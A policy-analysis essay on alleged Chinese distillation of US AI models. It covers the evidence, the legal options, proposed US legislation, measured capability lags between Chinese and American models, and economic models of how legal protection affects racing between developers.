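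These are one company's counts of what its competitors did, and nobody outside the company has verified them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank that favours a stronger response, gives the same warning. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and has long lobbied for limits on chip sales to China. But some of its evidence is specific. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

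The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a company learned. An exchange is one request and one response, so a long programming session may contain hundreds, and some answers will have been useless for training. Even if all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges had produced training examples, they would be less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train its own small models on R1's answers. On these figures, Claude can't have been a major source for DeepSeek unless the examples were unusually valuable. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models. According to an article in Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to harvest its models' answers systematically.

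### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

American security agencies think it largely does. In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name the four companies in the table together with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe it has made development much faster and cheaper. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic had said in February that the Chinese advances depended on such extraction "in significant part".

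Toner told the Senate in April that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She thinks other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much.

On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several public rankings. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model compressed "a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. But Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that if distillation contributed to K3 at all, it did so "to a relatively small degree". He added that anyone who thought Chinese companies made good models only by theft was "in for an awakening".

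Lambert's best evidence is K3's design. Moonshot reported that a new architecture and better data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. One new component of the architecture is related to an idea academics published in late 2024. Claude's answers do not show how to design such a component, so this part of the improvement came from Moonshot's own engineers and from open research.

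But K3's design doesn't show how Moonshot trained it to write code and use tools. Both are among K3's strengths, and Anthropic says Moonshot targeted both in its 3.4 million exchanges. A developer with an excellent architecture could still save months of work by training on a rival's answers. Lambert judged K3 from its release materials and scores, neither of which shows where the training data came from. Scores are also weak evidence that copying has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models, because good engineering can narrow it too. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark results alone cannot separate the two causes.

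The House committees' own report contains further evidence. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the report, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Zhipu could not simply have signed up to use Mythos Preview. It may have distilled weaker models, or strong ones that went on public sale in the meantime, but it must have done much of the remaining work itself.

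Toner's position seems the best supported. The alleged campaigns are too large and persistent to have been worthless to the companies paying for them, and DeepSeek's experiment shows that a student model can gain a lot from distillation. But nobody has published the comparison needed to measure its contribution, between a Chinese frontier model trained with American models' answers and one trained without them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular developer. The three agencies may have better classified evidence, but what they have made public doesn't justify the word "core".

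### What the law says about a model's answers

Copyright is poorly suited to preventing distillation. A model's answers lack a human author, and the student model learns how to do something from many answers without needing to reproduce the wording of any. American developers would also find a copyright claim awkward to make, because they are defending lawsuits over their own training data by arguing that learning from a text is fair use.

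Patents are no better at preventing distillation. A patent on the teacher's architecture or training method covers only that architecture or method, and the student's developer can use different ones. Nobody can now patent the basic idea of distillation, which has been public since 2015. An American patent also gives its owner no right to stop a company from training a model in Hangzhou.

Trade secret claims are more arguable. A distiller could plead reverse engineering, and could also argue that the answers are not secret because the developer shows them to every paying customer. The developer could reply that the secret is the skill and data behind the answers, and that a company that lied about its identity to get the answers used improper means.

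The nearest precedent may be *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife kept a secret database of life insurance rates and let the public look up individual quotes for free. A competitor used an automated program to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to reject Compulife's claim merely because anyone could look up each quote, since taking enough of them could amount to taking the database. An AI developer could make the same argument about 28.8 million exchanges. But Compulife's competitor copied a large part of the secret itself, while a distilled student has different weights from the teacher and resembles it only in behaviour. No court seems to have decided whether that resemblance is enough to count as taking the secret.

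The claim would be stronger for reasoning that the developer hides. Anthropic says that Moonshot at one stage tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A provider that shows customers only a summary of these traces can plausibly say that it took reasonable measures to keep the full traces secret.

Terms of service forbid distillation, but they are hard to enforce against a foreign company. The developer would have to prove who was behind the accounts and quantify its losses. It would also need an American court with jurisdiction over the company and assets in the United States to collect from, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, companies also find it hard to stop rivals from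 buying records of other people's conversations with a model. The buyer of such a record never agreed to the developer's terms.

A contract claim might fail even against an American defendant. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from the site. The judge reasoned in part that X was using its terms to control copying that federal copyright law leaves to others. A distiller could argue that terms restricting the use of uncopyrighted answers do much the same.

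Computer crime law does not clearly help either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a computer system does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A company that opens accounts under false names after the provider has banned it is in a weaker position, but few cases cover that situation.

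### The response in Washington

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. The memorandum imposes no penalties, but it commits the government to tell American developers what it learns about these campaigns, help them coordinate, work out good defences with them, and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability measures and more attention to the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Government Executive (2026) reported that a June memorandum from the president directs the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to help companies keep their models from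 being stolen or copied.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House on 15 April 2026. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that specifically forbid such use. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, timing and pattern of the queries. The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to restrict exports to them, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets.

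The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Huizenga offered its text as an amendment to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it to give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

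Senators from both parties introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act, on 5 August. It would expose the foreign companies responsible, help developers detect them, and authorise export controls and financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). A milder House bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

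Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsors the October bill, worries about money as much as secrecy. He told Johnson that a country can stay six to twelve months behind, copy "for 5 to 10% of the spend", and then overtake when American investment falters. His estimate could be about right for making training examples, but it seems low for a whole frontier model, since the follower still has to pay for chips and the training run.

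None of these bills would give developers a property right in their models' answers. Jensen's proposal to make distillation a crime goes further in that respect. H.R. 8283 works through sanctions on foreigners, so an American company that trained on Claude's answers would face no new penalty. A British start-up could end up on the bill's list, because the bill as introduced covers any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack. But in its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), Congress's budget office (CBO) expects "very few additional people and entities" to be affected.

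Critics think the definition is too wide, according to a July summary by the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. They argue that terms of service are a weak basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They also say that the public list could depend too heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose, and that the bill does not protect safety research clearly enough. They would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would cover everything Anthropic has alleged, but not a foreign academic who uses an honest account and breaks the terms of service.

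Clarifying antitrust law might do more. American developers share some information about distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they limit it because their lawyers are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. Just Security's article recommends official guidance confirming that such sharing is lawful, like the guidance regulators issued on cybersecurity in 2014. This would help developers keep their know-how secret without giving them a new right against copying.

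Martindale reports that China's government has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American campaign as a sign that the United States is uneasy about China's progress, especially in open models.

### Developers who trained on other people's work

American developers trained their models on large amounts of text and images, much of it without permission, and now object when others train on what those models produce. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists have brought multiple lawsuits against them over their use of this material. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that Anthropic's keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies.

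The usual reply is that authorisation makes the difference. SCSP, for instance, accepts distillation as a standard technique but objects to systematic extraction by deception. This is partly right, because reading a public web page differs from opening thousands of accounts under false names to use a service that has refused to deal with you. But developers want to prohibit more than deception. A customer that pays under its real name and trains on the answers still breaks the terms, and would fall under H.R. 8283 if it were foreign. Many websites' terms also prohibited automated copying when AI companies collected their pages.

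The objection is therefore strong against the claim that developers own what their models teach, but much weaker against the argument from danger. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that is a reason to slow the spread of its abilities, whether or not the company that built it treated authors fairly. A government could act on that reason by restricting the dangerous abilities, without protecting a coding assistant's answers from competitors.

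### If answers had no legal protection

If Congress let anyone train on any model's answers, whatever the terms of service, little would change for Chinese developers. American law hardly restrains them now, and the accounts they allegedly used would still break rules that providers can enforce themselves. Providers could still refuse customers, check identities, limit each account's queries and close suspicious accounts, because none of this depends on owning the answers.

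The change would mostly affect companies that obey the terms today, such as American and European competitors with assets and reputations to lose. They could distil Claude or GPT openly, and capability would spread faster among them. How much faster is hard to say, because they already have a lawful alternative. An American start-up is not allowed to train a competing model on Claude's answers, but it can download an open-weight Chinese model, subject to its licence. If that model's developer had distilled Claude, the start-up would still gain some of Claude's skill.

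Providers would probably respond by revealing less. They already hide part of their models' reasoning and could hide more. Hiding it removes the most useful examples for training a student model, but also makes it harder for customers to check an answer and for outside researchers to study how the original model reached it. Providers could also screen customers more strictly, but Toner warns that efforts to stop distillation tend to flag legitimate users too. Anthropic is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

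A developer's strongest response to distillation would be to delay release. Suppose a follower needs four months to turn a new model's answers into a comparable model. If the developer releases its model as soon as it is ready, distillation can cut the follower's lag to four months. Keeping the model in-house for three months first would lengthen the lag to seven months, but the developer would lose three months' sales. But a follower can learn from whichever strong model is on sale. If OpenAI held a model back while Google sold one just as good, the follower would distil Google's, and OpenAI would lose revenue without gaining time. Delay would protect a lead only if the developer were well ahead of every other seller, or if all the leading companies held their models back together.

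## How long an AI lead lasts and what sets its length

Researchers measure a follower's lag by taking its best model and finding the last date on which the leader's best model was no better. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. It scores 151.6 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best American models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out.

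A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Without another good open-weight model, K2.6's five-month lag would have grown to six months by late May. Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day and averages the results, so the figure doesn't depend on which day someone checks.

### Putting models on one scale

Comparing models over several years is difficult because most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, soon become so easy that they no longer separate the good models from the best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, even when the models never took the same tests. Epoch AI's index uses this method.

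The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a simple version of the same idea, which comes from the statistics of school exams. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time, and if its ability is 2 units higher, it succeeds 88% of the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high score, while solving another easy task adds little.

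### The measured lags

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed models since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

Epoch AI also compared Chinese models with American ones, using releases up to December 2025. Since 2023, the Chinese models had been 7 months behind on average, with a lag of between 4 and 14 months. The lag was longest at the start, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024.

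The difference between the three-month lag for open-weight models and the seven-month lag for Chinese models is surprising, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. The estimates differ partly because some open-weight models are American. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model for a while, which reduced the open-weight lag to zero but did not reduce China's. Epoch AI also used different rules for deciding when a follower had caught up. In the open-weight comparisons, it counted a follower as level if the remaining difference in scores could be due to chance. Requiring a strictly higher score increased the 2026 open-weight lag from four months to six.

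Several newer measurements cover particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings up to October 2026.

| Measured by | Follower | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | open-weight models since 2023 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | general | 7 months (range 4–14) |
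| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open-weight models since January 2026 | general | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open-weight models | reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 months |

The UK institute had measured a lag in cyber skills of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its tests. The lower end of its 2026 range comes from short tasks that each test one skill, where Zhipu's GLM-5.2 roughly matched models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on a whole network, where GLM-5.2 roughly matched a model almost seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short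 tasks. It also can't tell whether the models stopped because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

The newest published figure is higher. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be only slightly further behind than CAISI had already placed DeepSeek in May.

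### Kimi K3

The size of the American lead depends heavily on the test, as results for Moonshot's K3, released in July, show. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a gap people had put at six to nine months was now perhaps three to five months.

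*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes, found K3 much further from the frontier in hacking. The benchmark uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to build a working attack for each flaw and gets partial credit for each stage. K3 scored 32%, significantly below the newest frontier models. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

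In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and only four publicly released closed models had completed it before. The institutes call these results preliminary because they ran only a few tests. Irregular, a security company, found a similar pattern in a separate test, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified success on the hardest set.

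The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 calculated K3's lag in general ability on two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on preliminary scores. The longer estimate seems better because Epoch's index covers a wider range of skills and gives more credit for hard tests. It also fits the judgement of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, that K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six (*On Kimi K3*).

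### What the measures miss

Developers can train their models towards well-known tests, which makes a lag look shorter than it is. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test that CAISI built, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly.

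DeepSeek may not have gained the six months by tuning. A test on which two models both score close to 100% is too easy to measure the gap between them, whether or not anyone trained for it. CAISI's tests were both harder and less familiar, so its results can't separate the two effects. They still show that public benchmarks alone are a poor basis for saying that a follower has caught up.

These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic then kept it from general sale. Epoch AI's index has no score for it, but scaling01 estimates from Anthropic's own figures that it would score about 161, compared with 156 for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic put on sale that April. Comparing only the products on sale would therefore have underestimated the American lead.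 Chinese developers may hold models back too, but they have less reason to if they want users and attention.

Mythos Preview also shows why looking back can make a lead seem too short. K3's lag of about five months measures how long after American models it reached the same level. A Chinese model may take longer to match Mythos Preview, which was a large jump. K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, and Moonshot's models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so at that pace they would need about eight more months to reach 161. scaling01's projections, based on the trends of Moonshot and Zhipu, put the wait at eight to nine months after Mythos Preview's announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a group gives 11 months. All of these estimates could be wrong by several months because they assume that progress continues at a steady rate.

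The forward-looking lag is the relevant one for estimating how long a dangerous ability will take to spread. But a single ability can spread faster than general skill. The House committees reported that a Zhipu model matched Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks after only five months. A model can also do harm while it is still well behind. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

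News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the Chinese shortfall in scores at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it was around 3% by October. Dividing a score gap by the speed of progress converts it into a lag. A 6-point gap is six months if the leader gains 12 points a year, but two months if it gains 36. A lag measured in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. Mowshowitz makes this point about K3, writing that the lag is fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

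The 2026 figures together suggest that the best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American models on sale, and somewhat further behind the best American models if unreleased ones are counted.

### A formula for the lag

A follower may be behind because it has less computing power (compute), outdated know-how, or both. A simple model shows how much each contributes.

Suppose the leader reaches some capability today, using r times as much compute as the follower has. The follower's compute grows by a factor of c each year, so after t years it has cᵗ times as much as today. Better methods reduce the compute that the capability requires by a factor of a each year. The follower's know-how lags the leader's by τ years, so after t years its methods are a^(t − τ) times as efficient as the leader's are today.

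The follower catches up when its extra compute and its better methods together make up for the leader's head start, which happens when

cᵗ × a^(t − τ) = r.

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the lag:

**t = (ln r + τ ln a) / (ln a + ln c)**

The fraction divides the distance the follower has to cover by the follower's speed. The distance consists of a compute gap, ln r, and a know-how gap, τ ln a.

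Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a = 6 is a reasonable starting point. The other inputs are illustrative, with the follower's compute tripling each year (c = 3) and the leader starting with five times as much compute as the follower (r = 5). The lag is then 10.4 months if the follower's know-how is six months old and 8.5 months if it is three months old. It is still 6.7 months if the follower knows everything the leader knows.

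Those 6.7 months come entirely from compute. Even a follower that received each of the leader's methods on the day it was discovered would have to wait until it had enough chips, or until better methods reduced the number it needed.

Nobody knows the true inputs, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change from the example | Lag if know-how is 6 months old | 3 months old | up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
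| none (a = 6, c = 3, r = 5) | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| slower algorithmic progress (a = 3) | 11.8 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| faster algorithmic progress (a = 20) | 9.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| larger compute gap (r = 10) | 13.3 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| smaller compute gap (r = 2) | 6.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| equal compute (r = 1) | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| follower's compute stops growing (c = 1) | 16.8 | 13.8 | 10.8 |

In the example, getting know-how a month sooner shortens the follower's lag by only about 0.6 months, because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits and could partly make up for older methods. If its compute stopped growing, for instance because of strict chip controls, getting know-how a month sooner would shorten the lag by a full month.

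Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag but increases the share of it that comes from older know-how. When methods improve threefold a year, using six-month-old know-how accounts for 3 months of an 11.8-month lag, or about a quarter. When they improve twentyfold, it accounts for 4.4 months out of 9.1, or almost half. If AI systems speed up AI research, methods will probably improve faster, giving developers more reason to protect their algorithmic secrets.

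### Comparing the formula with real models

Even with fully up-to-date know-how, the example gives a lead of 6.7 months, longer than the four months Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in 2026. Either some of the inputs are wrong or the formula leaves something out.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. In Epoch AI's data, K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. But Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5. At a sixfold improvement per year, better methods should have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.3 in that time.

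OpenAI may have used less compute than outsiders think. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations. If outsiders have also overestimated OpenAI's compute, r is smaller than it looks, at least for the final training run. With r = 2 and three-month-old know-how, the formula gives 4.7 months, which is close to the measured lag.

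Benchmark tuning and distillation could each explain some of the difference. Distillation would reduce the compute and data a follower needs. If it halved the compute needed, for example, the lag would shrink by 2.9 months in every table row where a = 6 and c = 3, except the one with equal compute.

Followers may also use their compute better. Lambert argues in Interconnects that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next big step. The leader has to run the experiments that fail, while the follower can go straight to an approach it has seen work. Chinese developers have also had fewer customers than American ones, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training. Comparing total chips therefore overstates the training advantage of a company that uses most of its chips to answer customers' questions.

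A follower doesn't always need to train a new model from scratch. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, when developers train it to reason, write code and use tools. A follower with good post-training methods can therefore improve a model without repeating the bulk-text training, which is the most expensive stage. But post-training also takes compute, and Zhipu said it had scaled up this stage, so GLM-5.3 doesn't show that know-how can fully replace chips.

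The formula's exact numbers are not very reliable, because it treats compute as one quantity, assumes that a better method helps small and large developers equally, and leaves out the weeks it takes to train and test a model. Its main lesson is that giving a follower all of the leader's know-how would shorten its lag but not remove it. That seems more reliable, because it holds for every set of inputs in the table except equal compute.

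### Compute also produces know-how

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because developers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, so gaining know-how also depends on compute. Lambert recalls joking with Moonshot's researchers that an average researcher at OpenAI might have the equivalent of a few thousand Nvidia H100 chips to work with, and says they were shocked.

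The compute gap therefore affects how old a follower's know-how is. A follower with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it discovers less itself and relies more on published papers, hiring and leaks. If its rivals stopped those leaks, its know-how would become more outdated. A follower with plenty of chips would rediscover many of the methods anyway. Protection should therefore delay a follower with few chips more than one with many, even though most of its lag comes from lacking chips rather than secrets.

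Moonshot is a partial counterexample, because it developed a more efficient architecture with far less compute than its American rivals. A chip shortage may push researchers towards more efficient methods. In such areas the follower's know-how is ahead of the leader's, so τ is in effect negative.

### How much of the lag law could change

The age of a follower's know-how depends on much more than law. Suppose weaker trade secret protection led to more leaks by suppliers and departing employees, which cut that age from six months to five. In the example, the lag would fall by about 19 days. The lag might fall by less, or even rise, if developers responded by letting fewer of their own staff see each secret. Removing every legal and practical barrier would shorten the lag by 3.7 months, but no change in the law could do that, because companies would still secure their servers.

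When two companies have the same amount of compute (r = 1), know-how is the only source of a lead. A developer whose methods were three months ahead of such a rival's would have a lead of just under two months, and would lose all of it if the rival learned those methods. The largest American developers are probably closer to this case than to the example with a fivefold gap. The strongest models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic put on sale between mid-February and mid-April 2026 all score between 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, too close to tell reliably which was best.

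Legal protection therefore has the most room to affect the leads that American developers hold over each other. They can sue one another in courts that both sides obey, and no large compute gap separates them. However, most of them are in California, where researchers can change employers freely and trade secret law seldom stops them from using what they remember. The law already fails to protect much of the lead that it could, so weakening it further would probably shorten even these leads by a few weeks at most.

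## How legal protection changes the incentive to race

Weaker legal protection would shorten most AI leads only slightly, but it could change how hard developers compete for a lead. A developer that can copy the winner has less reason to spend heavily on coming first (the prize effect). But copying also brings that developer closer to the leader, and close rivals tend to compete harder (the closeness effect).

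### The prize effect

Economists study the prize effect with models of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined several identical firms that each invest once in research. A larger investment makes an early discovery more likely but never certain. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, as if it had a perfect patent.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models a research race in which the winner gets one payoff and every other firm gets a smaller one by imitating the invention immediately and at no cost. Raising the winner's payoff makes firms do research faster, while raising the imitators' payoff slows firms' research at every moment until the deadline at which they would give up.

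The effect can be large. For two firms, Reinganum's formula gives each a research rate of 0.70 if imitators get nothing, 0.44 if they get half the winner's payoff, and 0.25 if they get all of it. These figures assume a winner's payoff of 1, no discounting, two units of time before the deadline, and a value of 1 for the model's remaining parameter. The rate stays above zero even when imitators get as much as the winner, because a firm that only waits may have nothing to copy. Png found that companies spent more on research where American states had strengthened trade secret law, which fits this model.

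Weaker protection might also let more firms into the race, and economic models differ on how existing firms would respond. In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research in advance. A new rival makes each of them invest less, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. In Reinganum's model, firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. A new rival makes each of them spend faster if protection is perfect, but may make them spend more slowly if losers can copy the winner. AI developers fall between the two models because they can stop a research project at any time but sign long contracts for computing power.

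### The closeness effect

These models can't show what happens when a follower catches up. As *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, a firm's past research in them doesn't improve its present chances of success, so no firm can pull ahead. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, split the race into two stages, so one firm can finish the first stage before the other. The leader then spends more than the follower, and both spend more if the follower catches up.

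*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) gives the best-known account of why close rivals try harder. In its model, two firms supply the same market and are either level or one step apart. Fierce price competition leaves level firms with almost no profit, so each has a lot to gain from getting ahead. A firm that is behind has less to gain, because catching up only brings it into the same price competition.

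In the model, the follower can also catch up by copying, without doing any research, at a rate h. The table applies the model's formulas to a market with the most intense competition possible, in which a firm one step ahead keeps half its revenue as profit.

| Copying rate h | Research rate of each firm when level | Share of time the firms are level | Average research spending | Advances of the frontier per unit of time |
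|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Easier copying has both effects here. It shortens a lead and makes it less valuable, so level firms do less research. But it also makes the firms level more often, which is when they push the frontier forward. Spending falls by 60%, but the frontier advances about a third faster.

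The second result depends on an assumption that doesn't suit AI. In this model, a follower automatically learns the leader's previous step, so the lead can never grow beyond one step and the leader does no research while ahead. The leading AI developers do keep working while ahead. Still, the example shows that weaker protection could reduce developers' spending without slowing the technology down.

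Aghion and colleagues also tested the model on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Industries whose firms were technologically close innovated more at any level of competition. The rise and fall still appeared when they used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authorities as outside shocks to competition. This is good evidence that closeness matters, but the changes in competition had little to do with trade secrets.

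### A contest that includes both effects

A simple contest model shows when each effect is larger. Two developers, a leader and a follower, compete for a prize worth V. The loser copies the winner and gets a share s of V. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The follower has older know-how, so a unit of effort costs it k times as much as it costs the leader.

Winning is worth (1 − s)V more than losing. If the leader puts in effort x and the follower y, the leader gains from more effort until

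(1 − s)V × y/(x + y)² = 1,

and the follower until

(1 − s)V × x/(x + y)² = k.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x = ky, so the leader puts in k times the follower's effort. The follower pays k times as much for each unit, so both spend the same amount:

**spending by each side = (1 − s) × V × k/(1 + k)²**

The first factor is the prize effect. The last one is the closeness effect, and it is largest when k = 1, where the two are equally good. With V = 100:

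| Loser's share s | Follower's cost k | Spending by each side | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16.0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 17.8 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 13.3 | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 25.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20.0 | 50% |

Suppose weaker law halves the follower's disadvantage, from 4 to 2. Both sides then spend more than before if the law also lets the loser copy a fifth of the prize, but less if it lets the loser copy two fifths. At 28%, the two effects cancel and spending doesn't change.

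The last two rows matter most for the United States, because its leading developers are nearly level. When rivals are level, weaker law can't bring them closer, so only the prize effect remains and spending falls. When they are slightly apart, reducing k from 1.2 to 1.1 raises spending by less than 1%. In this model, then, weaker trade secret law would make the leading American developers race a little less. It could make them race more against a distant follower, but American law has little effect on what Chinese followers copy.

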